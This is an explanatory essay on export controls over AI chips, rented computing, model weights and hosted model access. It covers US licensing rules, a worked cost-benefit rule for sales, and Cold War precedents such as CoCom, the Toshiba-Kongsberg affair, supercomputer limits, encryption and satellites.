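# Commercial sale of strategically sensitive AI and the risk of its reaching hostile or unstable users

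## What is being sold, to whom, and what can go wrong

Artificial intelligence is a commercial product with military, intelligence and criminal uses. Companies sell the specialised chips that AI systems run on, rent out computers containing them, supply the systems themselves, and charge for access to them over the internet. Most buyers want help with software, advertising or research, but the same goods can help an army choose targets or a criminal gang hack a bank, so governments can forbid some sales. In the United States, that power lies mainly with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

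Refusing a sale also reduces the customer revenue that now pays for most of the research keeping a country's technology ahead. In the United States, this reliance on customers is fairly new. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) puts the federal government's share of national research and development spending at 65 percent in 1960 and 19 percent in 2024, while private business's share rose from 33 to 75 percent. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production, and firms that depended on government money had little reason to fight the government over exports. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, reports no prime contracts with the government, and in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated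 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*.

It is harder to say how much research would be lost along with the sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, models a complete end to American chip sales in China. In the model, US firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Because they spent 17.7 percent of revenue on R&D in 2024, their R&D falls by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. This figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what present controls cost, because the model covers every kind of chip, including sensors, and assumes that R&D moves in step with revenue. Another objection is that chip factories already sell everything they can make, so other buyers would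 take the chips that China no longer bought. Bloomfield and Gordon grant this for the short run, but reply that firms plan long-term research around the size of the market they expect to have.

Others worry that a sale could arm someone dangerous or strengthen a competitor who will later stop buying. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy piece, argues that China admits foreign firms only until it has absorbed their technology, then pushes them out. On that view, the seller permanently loses its advantage in exchange for temporary revenue. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly stopped exports of the two most advanced models from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy them, as Reuters (2026) reported from a copy of the order.

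The US government wants both things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the country to spreading American technology abroad for legitimate commerce and, in the same sentence, to keeping it from anyone who would threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the current American regulatory term for AI.)

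### Why a model is unlike a fighter jet

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military, intelligence or criminal uses. This includes machine tools and nearly everything in AI. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) raised the possibility that AI would be an especially awkward case because the development, training and deployment of military systems could be hard to distinguish from those of economic ones. If so, inspecting the product helps very little, and officials have to judge the buyer and the buyer's plans instead. For example, the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that finds security flaws in other people's software.

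IP-intensive technology is technology whose value lies mostly in information, such as designs, code or know-how, so a copy is nearly as good as the original. An AI model is close to a pure example. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

A fighter jet also contains valuable information, but copying one takes an aerospace industry. Jets wear out, and keeping them in service takes engines, tyres, munitions and trained mechanics, often from the original supplier. A supplier that falls out with the buyer cannot take the jets back, but it can withhold this support until fewer of them can fly. Model weights do not wear out, and the buyer can copy them overnight at almost no cost and pass them to an ally, while the seller has no way of counting the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore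 places weights nearer to encryption software than to uranium centrifuges, and concludes that governments should put their controls on hardware, which can be inspected.

This contrast can be overstated. A very large model needs a lot of hardware, so its user depends on a supply of chips somewhat as a jet's operator depends on spare parts. A copied model also falls behind as its developer builds better ones, though it can still do damage.

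### What the buyer holds afterwards

AI capability changes hands in five main forms, and they differ most in what the seller can undo.

| What the firm sells | What the buyer holds afterwards | Can the seller take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Working hardware, usable for years | No; it can only stop later shipments and support |
| Rented computing | The results, including any model the buyer trained | The computing yes, the results no |
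| Model weights | A complete, copyable model | No |
| Hosted access (use over the internet, with the weights on the provider's servers) | The model's answers and whatever the buyer made from them | The access yes, the answers no |
| A whole company with its staff | Code, designs and people who know how to make more | Hardly; a government may unwind the purchase, but people remember what they learned |

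A seller keeps more control by renting out computing than by exporting the chips that provide it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compares the two. Once chips have left the country, the exporter can neither take them back nor control their use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large machine. A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and shut a customer off at any stage. But if the customer has already trained and downloaded a model, closing the account comes too late, because the customer keeps the model.

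Engineers have also suggested ways to make access to chips partly revocable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a cryptographic key unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new key. A thief or smuggler who couldn't get one would be left with a chip that ran slowly or not at all. This is a proposal, and it would have to withstand tampering by owners with strong reasons to try.

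When a data centre buys chips to rent out their computing power, the real concern may be its customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If the data centre takes on such customers only later, even years after the sale, its owner or operator must apply for a licence then.

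Sellers keep the most control over a model when they sell hosted access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer. Until 2026, foreign use of software running on American servers did not generally count as an export. Customers know they can be cut off, and this can lead them to build their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, whose signal the United States kept the ability to deny in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, even though Europe was an ally. Cutting off access also does not erase what a customer has learned from the model's answers. The customer can use those answers for distillation, which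 means training another model on them to copy the original's abilities.

How export controls apply to model weights depends heavily on whether the firm provides them to one customer or to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and software from the rules, so an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, largely falls outside controls that could block a private sale of the same file to a single foreign firm.

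The sale of a company is the most unusual item in the table, because the company's most valuable part is its staff, who can leave. Woodward and Rogoyski think controls on AI can become largely ineffective over time as experts move to where the pay and the computers are best. A purchase can also change a firm's legal position even if the firm stays where it is. The November 2026 rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a cloud customer in a third country becomes a restricted customer if a Chinese parent buys it.

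### Four kinds of risky recipient

Most export controls are aimed at *hostile states* with stable governments. These states have money, engineers and spies, and can often get what they want some other way. They also have territory and trade to lose, so ordinary deterrence works on them to some extent, and their aims are reasonably well known.

A *friendly state that may collapse or change sides* poses a different problem because officials judge the government in office, and the chips may outlast it. The risk exists even if nothing is wrong with the buyer at the time of the sale. The distinction between revocable and irrevocable forms matters most here, because a provider can cut off rented computing or hosted access on the day of a coup, but chips stored in the country go to whoever controls the warehouse.

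A *non-state group*, such as a gang or a terrorist organisation, usually wants much less computing power than a state and has far fewer ways to get it. It seldom applies for a licence, and instead opens an account under a false name or downloads a model. It may also have no territory to retaliate against. Non-state groups and fragile friendly governments are both *unstable actors*, meaning recipients whose political alignment may change suddenly or whom ordinary deterrence does not restrain.

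The last kind is an *honest buyer who is robbed or resells*. Diversion occurs when a lawfully sold item reaches a user, or is put to a use, that the seller's government did not approve. The buyer may have been careless with its passwords, or may have sold surplus servers to a dealer without asking questions. Officials therefore need to examine the buyer's security and customers more than its intentions. In November 2026, BIS judged that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carried a higher than normal risk of diversion, and began to require licences for advanced chips going there. It exempted buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption assumes that chips are more secure with American-owned buyers, which seems plausible for deliberate resale but rather less so for theft.

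### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or person, or for a given use. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements*. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another.

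The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out how BIS handles a licence application. Within nine days of registering it, BIS approves it, gives notice that it intends to deny it, returns it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and any that miss the deadline are treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees and finally to the President. The process should take at most 90 days, but that limit excludes time spent on several things, including talks with the applicant and pre-licence checks, in which officials establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. If the foreign government or the buyer prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

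The resulting licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, subject to any conditions. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when granting it, and a false statement makes it void from the start. BIS may also revoke the licence without notice, which stops further lawful shipments but does not remove chips already installed abroad.

Two special rules extend these controls beyond ordinary shipments. One covers the *deemed export*, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an American laboratory that shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Iranian engineer has exported them to Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the rule to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people read and edit, but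 not to the compiled form that machines run. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not cover US permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule can apply to what they share with their own staff.

An *is-informed letter* lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one named company immediately, without general rulemaking, even for items that no existing rule controls. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes the agency using such letters to act before its slower regulations are ready, as it did with chip companies in 2022. This faster process involves less scrutiny. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took this form, and no other department reviewed it beforehand; the head of BIS told Congress that the law required no such review,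 S&P Global (2026) reported.

Last, *foreign availability* is the extent to which a refused buyer can get an equivalent from another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's four criteria, the item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality. A handful of similar chips for sale at a Shenzhen market would not meet these criteria.

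### A rule for weighing a sale

These pieces fit into a simple decision rule. It is an illustration, and no licensing office uses it in this form. Permit the sale if

**B > d × H × (1 − s)**

where B is the benefit of selling, d the chance of diversion, H the harm if diversion happens, and s the share of that harm that would happen anyway because the recipient would find a substitute. The right-hand side is the expected harm that the sale itself adds.

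In an invented case, B = $2 billion, d = 5 percent and H = $100 billion. If substitutes would bring about half the harm anyway (s = 0.5), the sale adds 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = $2.5 billion of expected harm. This exceeds B, so the sale should be refused. At s = 0.7 the added harm drops to $1.5 billion and the sale should be permitted. The two sides balance at s = 0.6. If the product is hosted access rather than chips, and cutting off a misbehaving customer would avoid half the harm, the expected harm at s = 0.5 is $1.25 billion and the sale should be permitted. A firm selling revocable access may therefore win permission where a firm selling hardware would not, provided somebody notices the misuse in time.

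Much depends on s, which varies with the recipient. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this for decisions about releasing AI models. It assumes that each actor denied a model finds an adequate substitute after a random wait, through theft, distillation, a middleman or a foreign rival's release. If substitutes turn up at a rate λ per year, the chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's baseline assumes a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, the chance of a substitute is about 38 percent after six months and 61 percent after a year. Used as rough stand-ins for s, these figures give expected harms of $3.1 billion and $1.9 billion in the invented case, so the verdict changes with the period officials choose. For opportunistic users with hardly any other route, λ is near zero and the full $5 billion counts.

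Commey also notes that refusing to sell a model can hurt defenders. Hospitals and small software projects need capable models to defend themselves. In the baseline, they take about 1.4 years to find a substitute, longer than sophisticated adversaries do, so withholding a model delays them more. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh this effect. In the rule above, the defenders' loss has to be counted in B, although a company's sales figures will not show it.

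The worked example also assumes far more precise estimates than anyone has. At s = 0.5, the answer changes from refuse to permit if d is 3 percent instead of 5, and nobody can estimate the chance of diversion that finely for a new product. A realistic range for d of 1 to 10 percent would give expected harm between $0.5 billion and $5 billion. The value of s also depends partly on the sellers' own decisions. If every exporting country permits the sale because it expects the buyer to get the goods elsewhere, the buyer will be able to do so.

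Averages are also a poor way to account for catastrophes. Suppose that diversion carried a one in a hundred chance of a $10 trillion disaster on top of the ordinary risk. H would roughly double, and the sale that passed at s = 0.7 would fail with about $3 billion of expected harm. The decision would then depend on a probability that nobody can estimate from past events. For this kind of reason, Commey keeps irreversible losses as a separate term and leaves others to supply the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

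B also changes after a sale. The revenue may pay for research that keeps the seller ahead, but the purchase may also strengthen a competitor. A refusal may deprive that competitor of good components or give it a protected home market. ITIF's figures give some idea of how much Chinese firms might gain from such a market. ITIF estimates that American firms would lose $77 billion in the first year without China, of which Chinese firms would pick up only about $9 billion and South Korean firms more than twice as much. But the model divides the lost sales according to 2022 market shares, so it cannot capture a determined Chinese effort to replace American suppliers, which is what opponents of controls fear most.

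The rule adds up benefits and harms as if one person received them all, but the company collects the revenue while other people, often in other countries, suffer most of the damage. Commey represents this with the share of harm that a firm bears itself. If that share were a tenth, the firm in the example would weigh $0.25 billion of expected harm against $2 billion of benefit, and would sell in every case above.

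## Export controls from the Cold War to 2000

In the decision rule above, refusing a sale prevents little harm if the buyer can go to another seller. In 1949, the United States and its allies tried to deal with that problem by setting up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites.

### CoCom and its quarrels

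CoCom met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By the mid-1970s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and its targets were the Warsaw Pact, China, Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam, according to the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The members kept common lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods, which each applied through its own laws. To sell a listed item to the East, a firm needed its government to request an exception and all the other members to agree. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, counts this power to block another member's exports among CoCom's main features.

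Unanimity favoured the strictest member, usually the United States. Western Europe did far more business with the Soviet bloc, so a veto that did little harm to American firms could lose a German machine-tool maker an important customer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that technology was reaching the bloc through approved exceptions, ambiguous readings of the lists and perhaps deliberate violations. Some members' laws covered products but not technical data. The United States also claimed authority over goods after they left the country, so a French buyer needed Washington's permission to resell an American computer to Poland. Allied governments tended to see this as enforcing another country's foreign policy, and the major ones had no equivalent law.

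The allies had their own complaints about Washington's slow decisions and what they considered its inflexible view of what to control, according to *Export Controls*, a 1979 review by GAO, the congressional audit office. The worst quarrel came in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and the administration gave way within months. Five years later, a National Academies panel found that the episode had reinforced a view of the United States as an unreliable supplier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

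### Know-how and finished goods

The Defense Science Board's 1976 study is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired its task force. Détente had opened the Soviet market, and the Pentagon wanted to know which exports it should worry about. Four subcommittees looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that a country gains most from learning how to design and manufacture a product, and learns rather little from the finished product, since engineers who take one apart rarely discover how to make it.

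The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Building a complete factory for the buyer ranked highest, along with joint ventures and licences that include extensive teaching. Product sales without operating or maintenance data ranked near the bottom, just above sales brochures and trade exhibits. A deal's label was a poor guide to how much knowledge it transferred, because a bare patent licence gives permission but almost no knowledge, while a licence with two years of training can convey nearly everything.

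Manufacturing equipment fell somewhere in between. It doesn't show a buyer how to design anything, but the task force worried about "keystone" equipment, the one unusual machine needed to complete an otherwise ordinary production line.

Know-how needed separate treatment because nobody can take back a skill, and the recipient can build further advances on it. The task force therefore rejected *end-use statements*, in which buyers promise to use their purchases for civilian purposes, for controlling know-how or manufacturing equipment. It also had doubts about enforcing them for products, since sellers had a conflict of interest in having to report their own customers' violations. Governments had required sellers of large computers to keep staff on site and report monthly on how the machines were used, but even this could not guarantee that anyone would detect misuse. Permitted use of the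 computers also trained Soviet programmers.

If the buyer was on the same gradual path as the United States, officials had to weigh what it would gain from a sale now against what it would soon have anyway. If the United States had made a sudden leap, the task force wanted to withhold every key element of it. Licensing officials were giving routine product sales as much attention as deals that transferred manufacturing know-how. They received more than 200 applications a day, only about a tenth of them for Communist countries. The task force proposed clearing most product sales quickly and using the time saved to review the dangerous cases.

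That advice was convenient for a group that included many executives whose companies sold products. But it would also have restricted technology deals that some companies in the same industries were making for cash or for exclusive access to Communist markets, so self-interest doesn't fully explain it. The harder problem is that some products are powerful in themselves. The task force made an exception for goods of direct military significance, but computers were already making that exception hard to apply.

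### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known scandal involved something close to keystone equipment. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that could cut metal along several axes at once. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The export papers described a much simpler machine. At Soviet insistence, the computer controls came from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, and the contract was worth less than $18 million, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Tech Monitor. Toshiba Machine's parent company later commissioned an inquiry, which described disguised machines, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

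The United States raised its suspicions with Japan in 1986, and Japan repeatedly denied them. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, dates Japan's admission to mid-1987, after the American press had reported the story and Congress had taken an interest. By then, the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software after the sale, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

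The Pentagon said that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to find. The claim is plausible, because a smoother propeller makes less noise, but the size of the effect is hard to establish, and *The Toshiba Case* gives no measurement. It reports that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and anti-submarine warfare. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The spy John Walker had been selling US Navy secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s, and probably alerted the Soviets to how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. The machines may well have helped, but they were one cause among several. The United States, like Japan and Norway, also let sensitive technology through. GAO reviewed eight sensitive exports to the Soviet Union from the 1970s and found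 that in one case the US government had licensed a product containing technology critical to anti-submarine warfare without recognising the risk.

In August 1987, American intelligence found what the CIA officer calls strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. This mattered because Japan's case against sanctions rested on the parent's innocence. Japan denied the charge, and one official said that Colin Powell, then a senior White House security official, left a briefing unconvinced. The administration opposed sanctions, preferring to work with the allies on better enforcement, but Congress imposed them in 1988. Japan had already revised its export-control procedures by then, so the sanctions can hardly have caused that change.

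### A cost the seller does not bear

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg shared less than $18 million in sales, while Western taxpayers had to pay to offset whatever the Soviet navy gained, a cost that economists call an *externality*.

The political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield set out a general theory of trade and security in *Power Politics and International Trade*, a 1993 article. Trade lets each country produce more efficiently, which frees workers and capital that its government can turn into military power. Trade with a rival therefore harms a country's security, even when the goods themselves are harmless. Private firms have no reason to take this harm into account, so governments have a reason to restrict the trade. Trade with an ally improves security through the same mechanism. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected allies to trade more with each other, and found that major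 powers had done so over much of the twentieth century. They also expected the effect to be stronger in a world with two dominant powers, where allies are less likely to defect, and their data supported this. Sales to unstable friendly countries are riskier on this theory, because strengthening an ally improves security only while it remains an ally.

Taken literally, the theory would count against selling wheat. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, narrow it to dual-use goods and work out how heavily a government should tax their export. Leaving aside the ordinary commercial reasons for taxing trade, their result has roughly this form:

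**t = (w × M − D) / ε**

Here t is the tax rate, and M is the share of each export dollar that ends up with the rival's military after passing through all intermediate producers. D is the share that comes back to the home country inside imported products, whose prices the tax would raise. The weight w is the importance of winning a conflict relative to consumption at home, and ε measures how easily foreign buyers can switch to other products.

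Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chips sold to China, of which roughly 20 cents in the dollar goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents returns in electronics. If, for illustration, w is 1 and ε is 2, the tax should be (0.20 − 0.10) / 2, or 5 percent. If Chinese buyers can switch more easily and ε is 5, the tax drops to 2 percent. Once w falls to a half, there is no security reason for a tax. A complete ban is a cruder substitute for governments that can't adjust a tax this finely.

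Foreign availability enters the formulas through ε, and it explains why a country that refuses to sell on its own achieves less than it hoped. In Alekseev and Lin's simulation of a conflict between the United States and China, American export policy is much more powerful when the whole Western coalition joins in, while reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. A serious limitation of their model is that trade does not affect the likelihood of war. If trade makes war less likely, or if cutting it off makes a rival more aggressive, controls based on these formulas will be too strict.

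The arguments of 1987 depended on much the same quantities, but the data were worse. The National Academies panel reported that the West was five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. It cited Defense Department studies estimating that free access to controlled technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. The department favoured controls, and its estimates imply that the United States would have to spend nearly $15 for every dollar the Soviet military saved.

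The National Academies panel also noticed a bias in government, which is less inclined to consider the costs that controls impose on industry because it does not directly incur them. But Richard Perle, who had run much of the Pentagon's campaign for tighter controls, dismissed competitiveness as "this year's slogan masquerading as a policy" and blamed "commercial greed" for undoing six years of work, according to Multinational Monitor (1987).

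### Supercomputers

CoCom dissolved in March 1994, after the end of the Cold War removed the common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and other former targets. When members refuse to sell the most sensitive goods, they tell one another within 60 days, but no member can veto another's sale, and one member's refusal does not bind the others. For the rest of the decade, American officials therefore had less help in deciding how to treat technologies that civilian industry was improving very quickly.

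The US government controlled supercomputer exports first, based on speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporting a machine above the threshold required a licence. In 1996 the Clinton administration also sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few other countries could buy almost nothing. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where civilian buyers could buy faster machines than military buyers could. McLoughlin and Fergusson record how the limits changed.

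| Date | Speed above which a sale to Russia or China needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

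The computer companies' weaker argument was that foreign rivals would take any sales they had to refuse. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that American firms dominated the market and that their only global competitors were three Japanese companies. Japan had coordinated its supercomputer exports with the United States since 1984 and was sometimes the stricter partner. When the United States raised the bilateral limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 without Japan's agreement, Japan would go only to 1,500. GAO also testified that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in third-tier countries.

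A Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments made a better argument. It argued that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable", and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Companies sold such computers in large numbers through dealers, lost track of them when customers upgraded, and designed them so that owners could add processors without help. On this view, it mattered little whether anyone in Germany or Japan sold an equivalent, because enough American machines would reach the buyers that the controls were meant to stop.

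GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for these claims. The study's threshold for losing track of a model ranged from 200 units to several thousand, and it never calculated what better tracking would cost. Nor did it assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the two departments had asked it to. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. GAO pointed out that the department had told Congress six months earlier that effective controls depended on it. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. GAO was probably right that a Chinese weapons laboratory could not easily buy a fast machine from a foreign supplier in 1998, and the Stanford study was right about where the technology was heading.

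The government's main fear was nuclear weapons. Simulating an explosion on a computer reduces the need for tests and helps a country hide its progress, but the simulation needs data from real tests, which only a few countries have. A June 1998 Energy Department study, described by GAO, concluded that faster computers would help China most, particularly if a treaty banned testing. India and Pakistan had just carried out tests and could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A country building its first crude bomb could manage with personal computers, so speed alone was a rather poor measure of danger.

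The 1996 rules also gave exporters the job of telling civilian customers from military ones, which is difficult in China without intelligence that companies don't have. The number of licences that the Commerce Department approved fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. During that period 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, GAO reported, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. (McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines. Russia eventually moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same closed city.)

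Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries and requiring officials to check the machines after delivery. The checks had limited value because an inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building but could seldom tell what it was calculating. China also allowed no visits until 1998. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 checks, although some of those machines had become too slow to need control.

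Meanwhile, owners were learning to link ordinary computers into clusters that did the work of one large machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted that clustering would spread computing power, but found the January 2001 increase in the export limit poorly justified because nobody had studied all the military uses of machines at the new speeds. The criticism was fair, but a better study might not have led to a lower limit.

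### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper must try, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

For most of the Cold War, the American government treated encryption as a weapon. It was on the State Department's munitions list, and the law did not require officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad when controlling items on that list. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on licences. Companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys, although the government's own standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys.

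Software companies complained that it was impractical to make one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. Foreign firms also sold strong encryption, and online shopping was about to make it a mass-market product. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* agreed in 2000 that comparable foreign products were readily available, since most industrialised countries had weaker controls. The government answered that foreign availability did not oblige it to make matters worse. A State Department official told a court that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. Even patchy controls could help the NSA if they kept strong encryption from becoming the default.

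Individuals were harder to control than companies. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict printed code, so anybody could mail the book to Europe, where readers could scan the code and turn it back into software.

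The courts had to decide whether this distinction made sense. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to mock the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not *hash functions*, common routines that turn any input into a short output of fixed length. Bernstein showed that a few pages of code could turn a hash function into an encryption system. He sued after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, even the academic paper about it.

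In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that a system requiring a licence before publication must therefore have strict safeguards, and that this one had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied once a case went to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

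The government had argued that it was regulating what code does, regardless of any ideas it might express. Fletcher answered that a little "direct functionality" could not remove constitutional protection. If it could, Fletcher reasoned, officials could one day require licenses for spoken commands to a computer. The dissenting judge thought that most people exported encryption code to protect their messages, and very few to make a scientific point. Internet Library notes that Judge Bright, who joined the majority, saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case. The ruling left open whether compiled code counts as speech.

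The case never became a binding precedent, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case before more judges, then sent it back to the original panel after the export rules changed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains. In a separate case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed that national security might still justify regulating it. The balance between free speech and national security remains unresolved and matters again for model weights, which a later section discusses.

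The administration had meanwhile been relaxing its controls. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to build, within two years, a *key recovery* system that would let investigators obtain a spare key. Business and privacy groups objected to the spare keys, and in 1998 the administration dropped the condition. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), the January 2000 rules let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government users without a licence, usually after a one-time review. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments without a licence. The rules still excluded seven countries that Washington accused of sponsoring terrorism.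 In February the department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

The lawsuits probably led the government to relax export controls sooner, but they don't fully explain how far it went. *Bernstein* concerned source code that scientists published, while the new rules also loosened controls on finished products that companies sold. Commercial pressure and the failure of key recovery seem to have mattered more in the decision on those products.

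### Satellites

In the satellite dispute, the buyer never really took possession of the product. From the late 1980s Washington allowed American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones. Several of the rockets failed, destroying satellites made by Hughes and Loral. The worst accident, in February 1996, killed people in a village near the launch site. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong, and engineers from the two companies helped investigate.

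The danger came from the companies' advice rather than the satellites, from which China learned little because American guards watched them before launch. Explaining why a rocket broke up also teaches its makers about missiles. In Bucy's terms, this was technical exchange with ongoing contact, one of the most effective ways of passing on know-how. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate, which concluded that the companies had given China help that could improve its missiles. The companies maintained that they had only done what any satellite customer does after a failed launch, but they later settled civil charges, Loral for $20 million in 2002 and Hughes, part of which Boeing had since bought, for $32 million in 2003.

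Before the committee finished, Congress passed a defence law in October 1998 that moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department back to the State Department's munitions list. The change applied to every destination, so a Canadian or French company that wanted an American satellite now had to go through the procedure for buying weapons. Supporters thought Commerce had been too close to the industry to police it. Manufacturers warned that customers in friendly countries would buy elsewhere.

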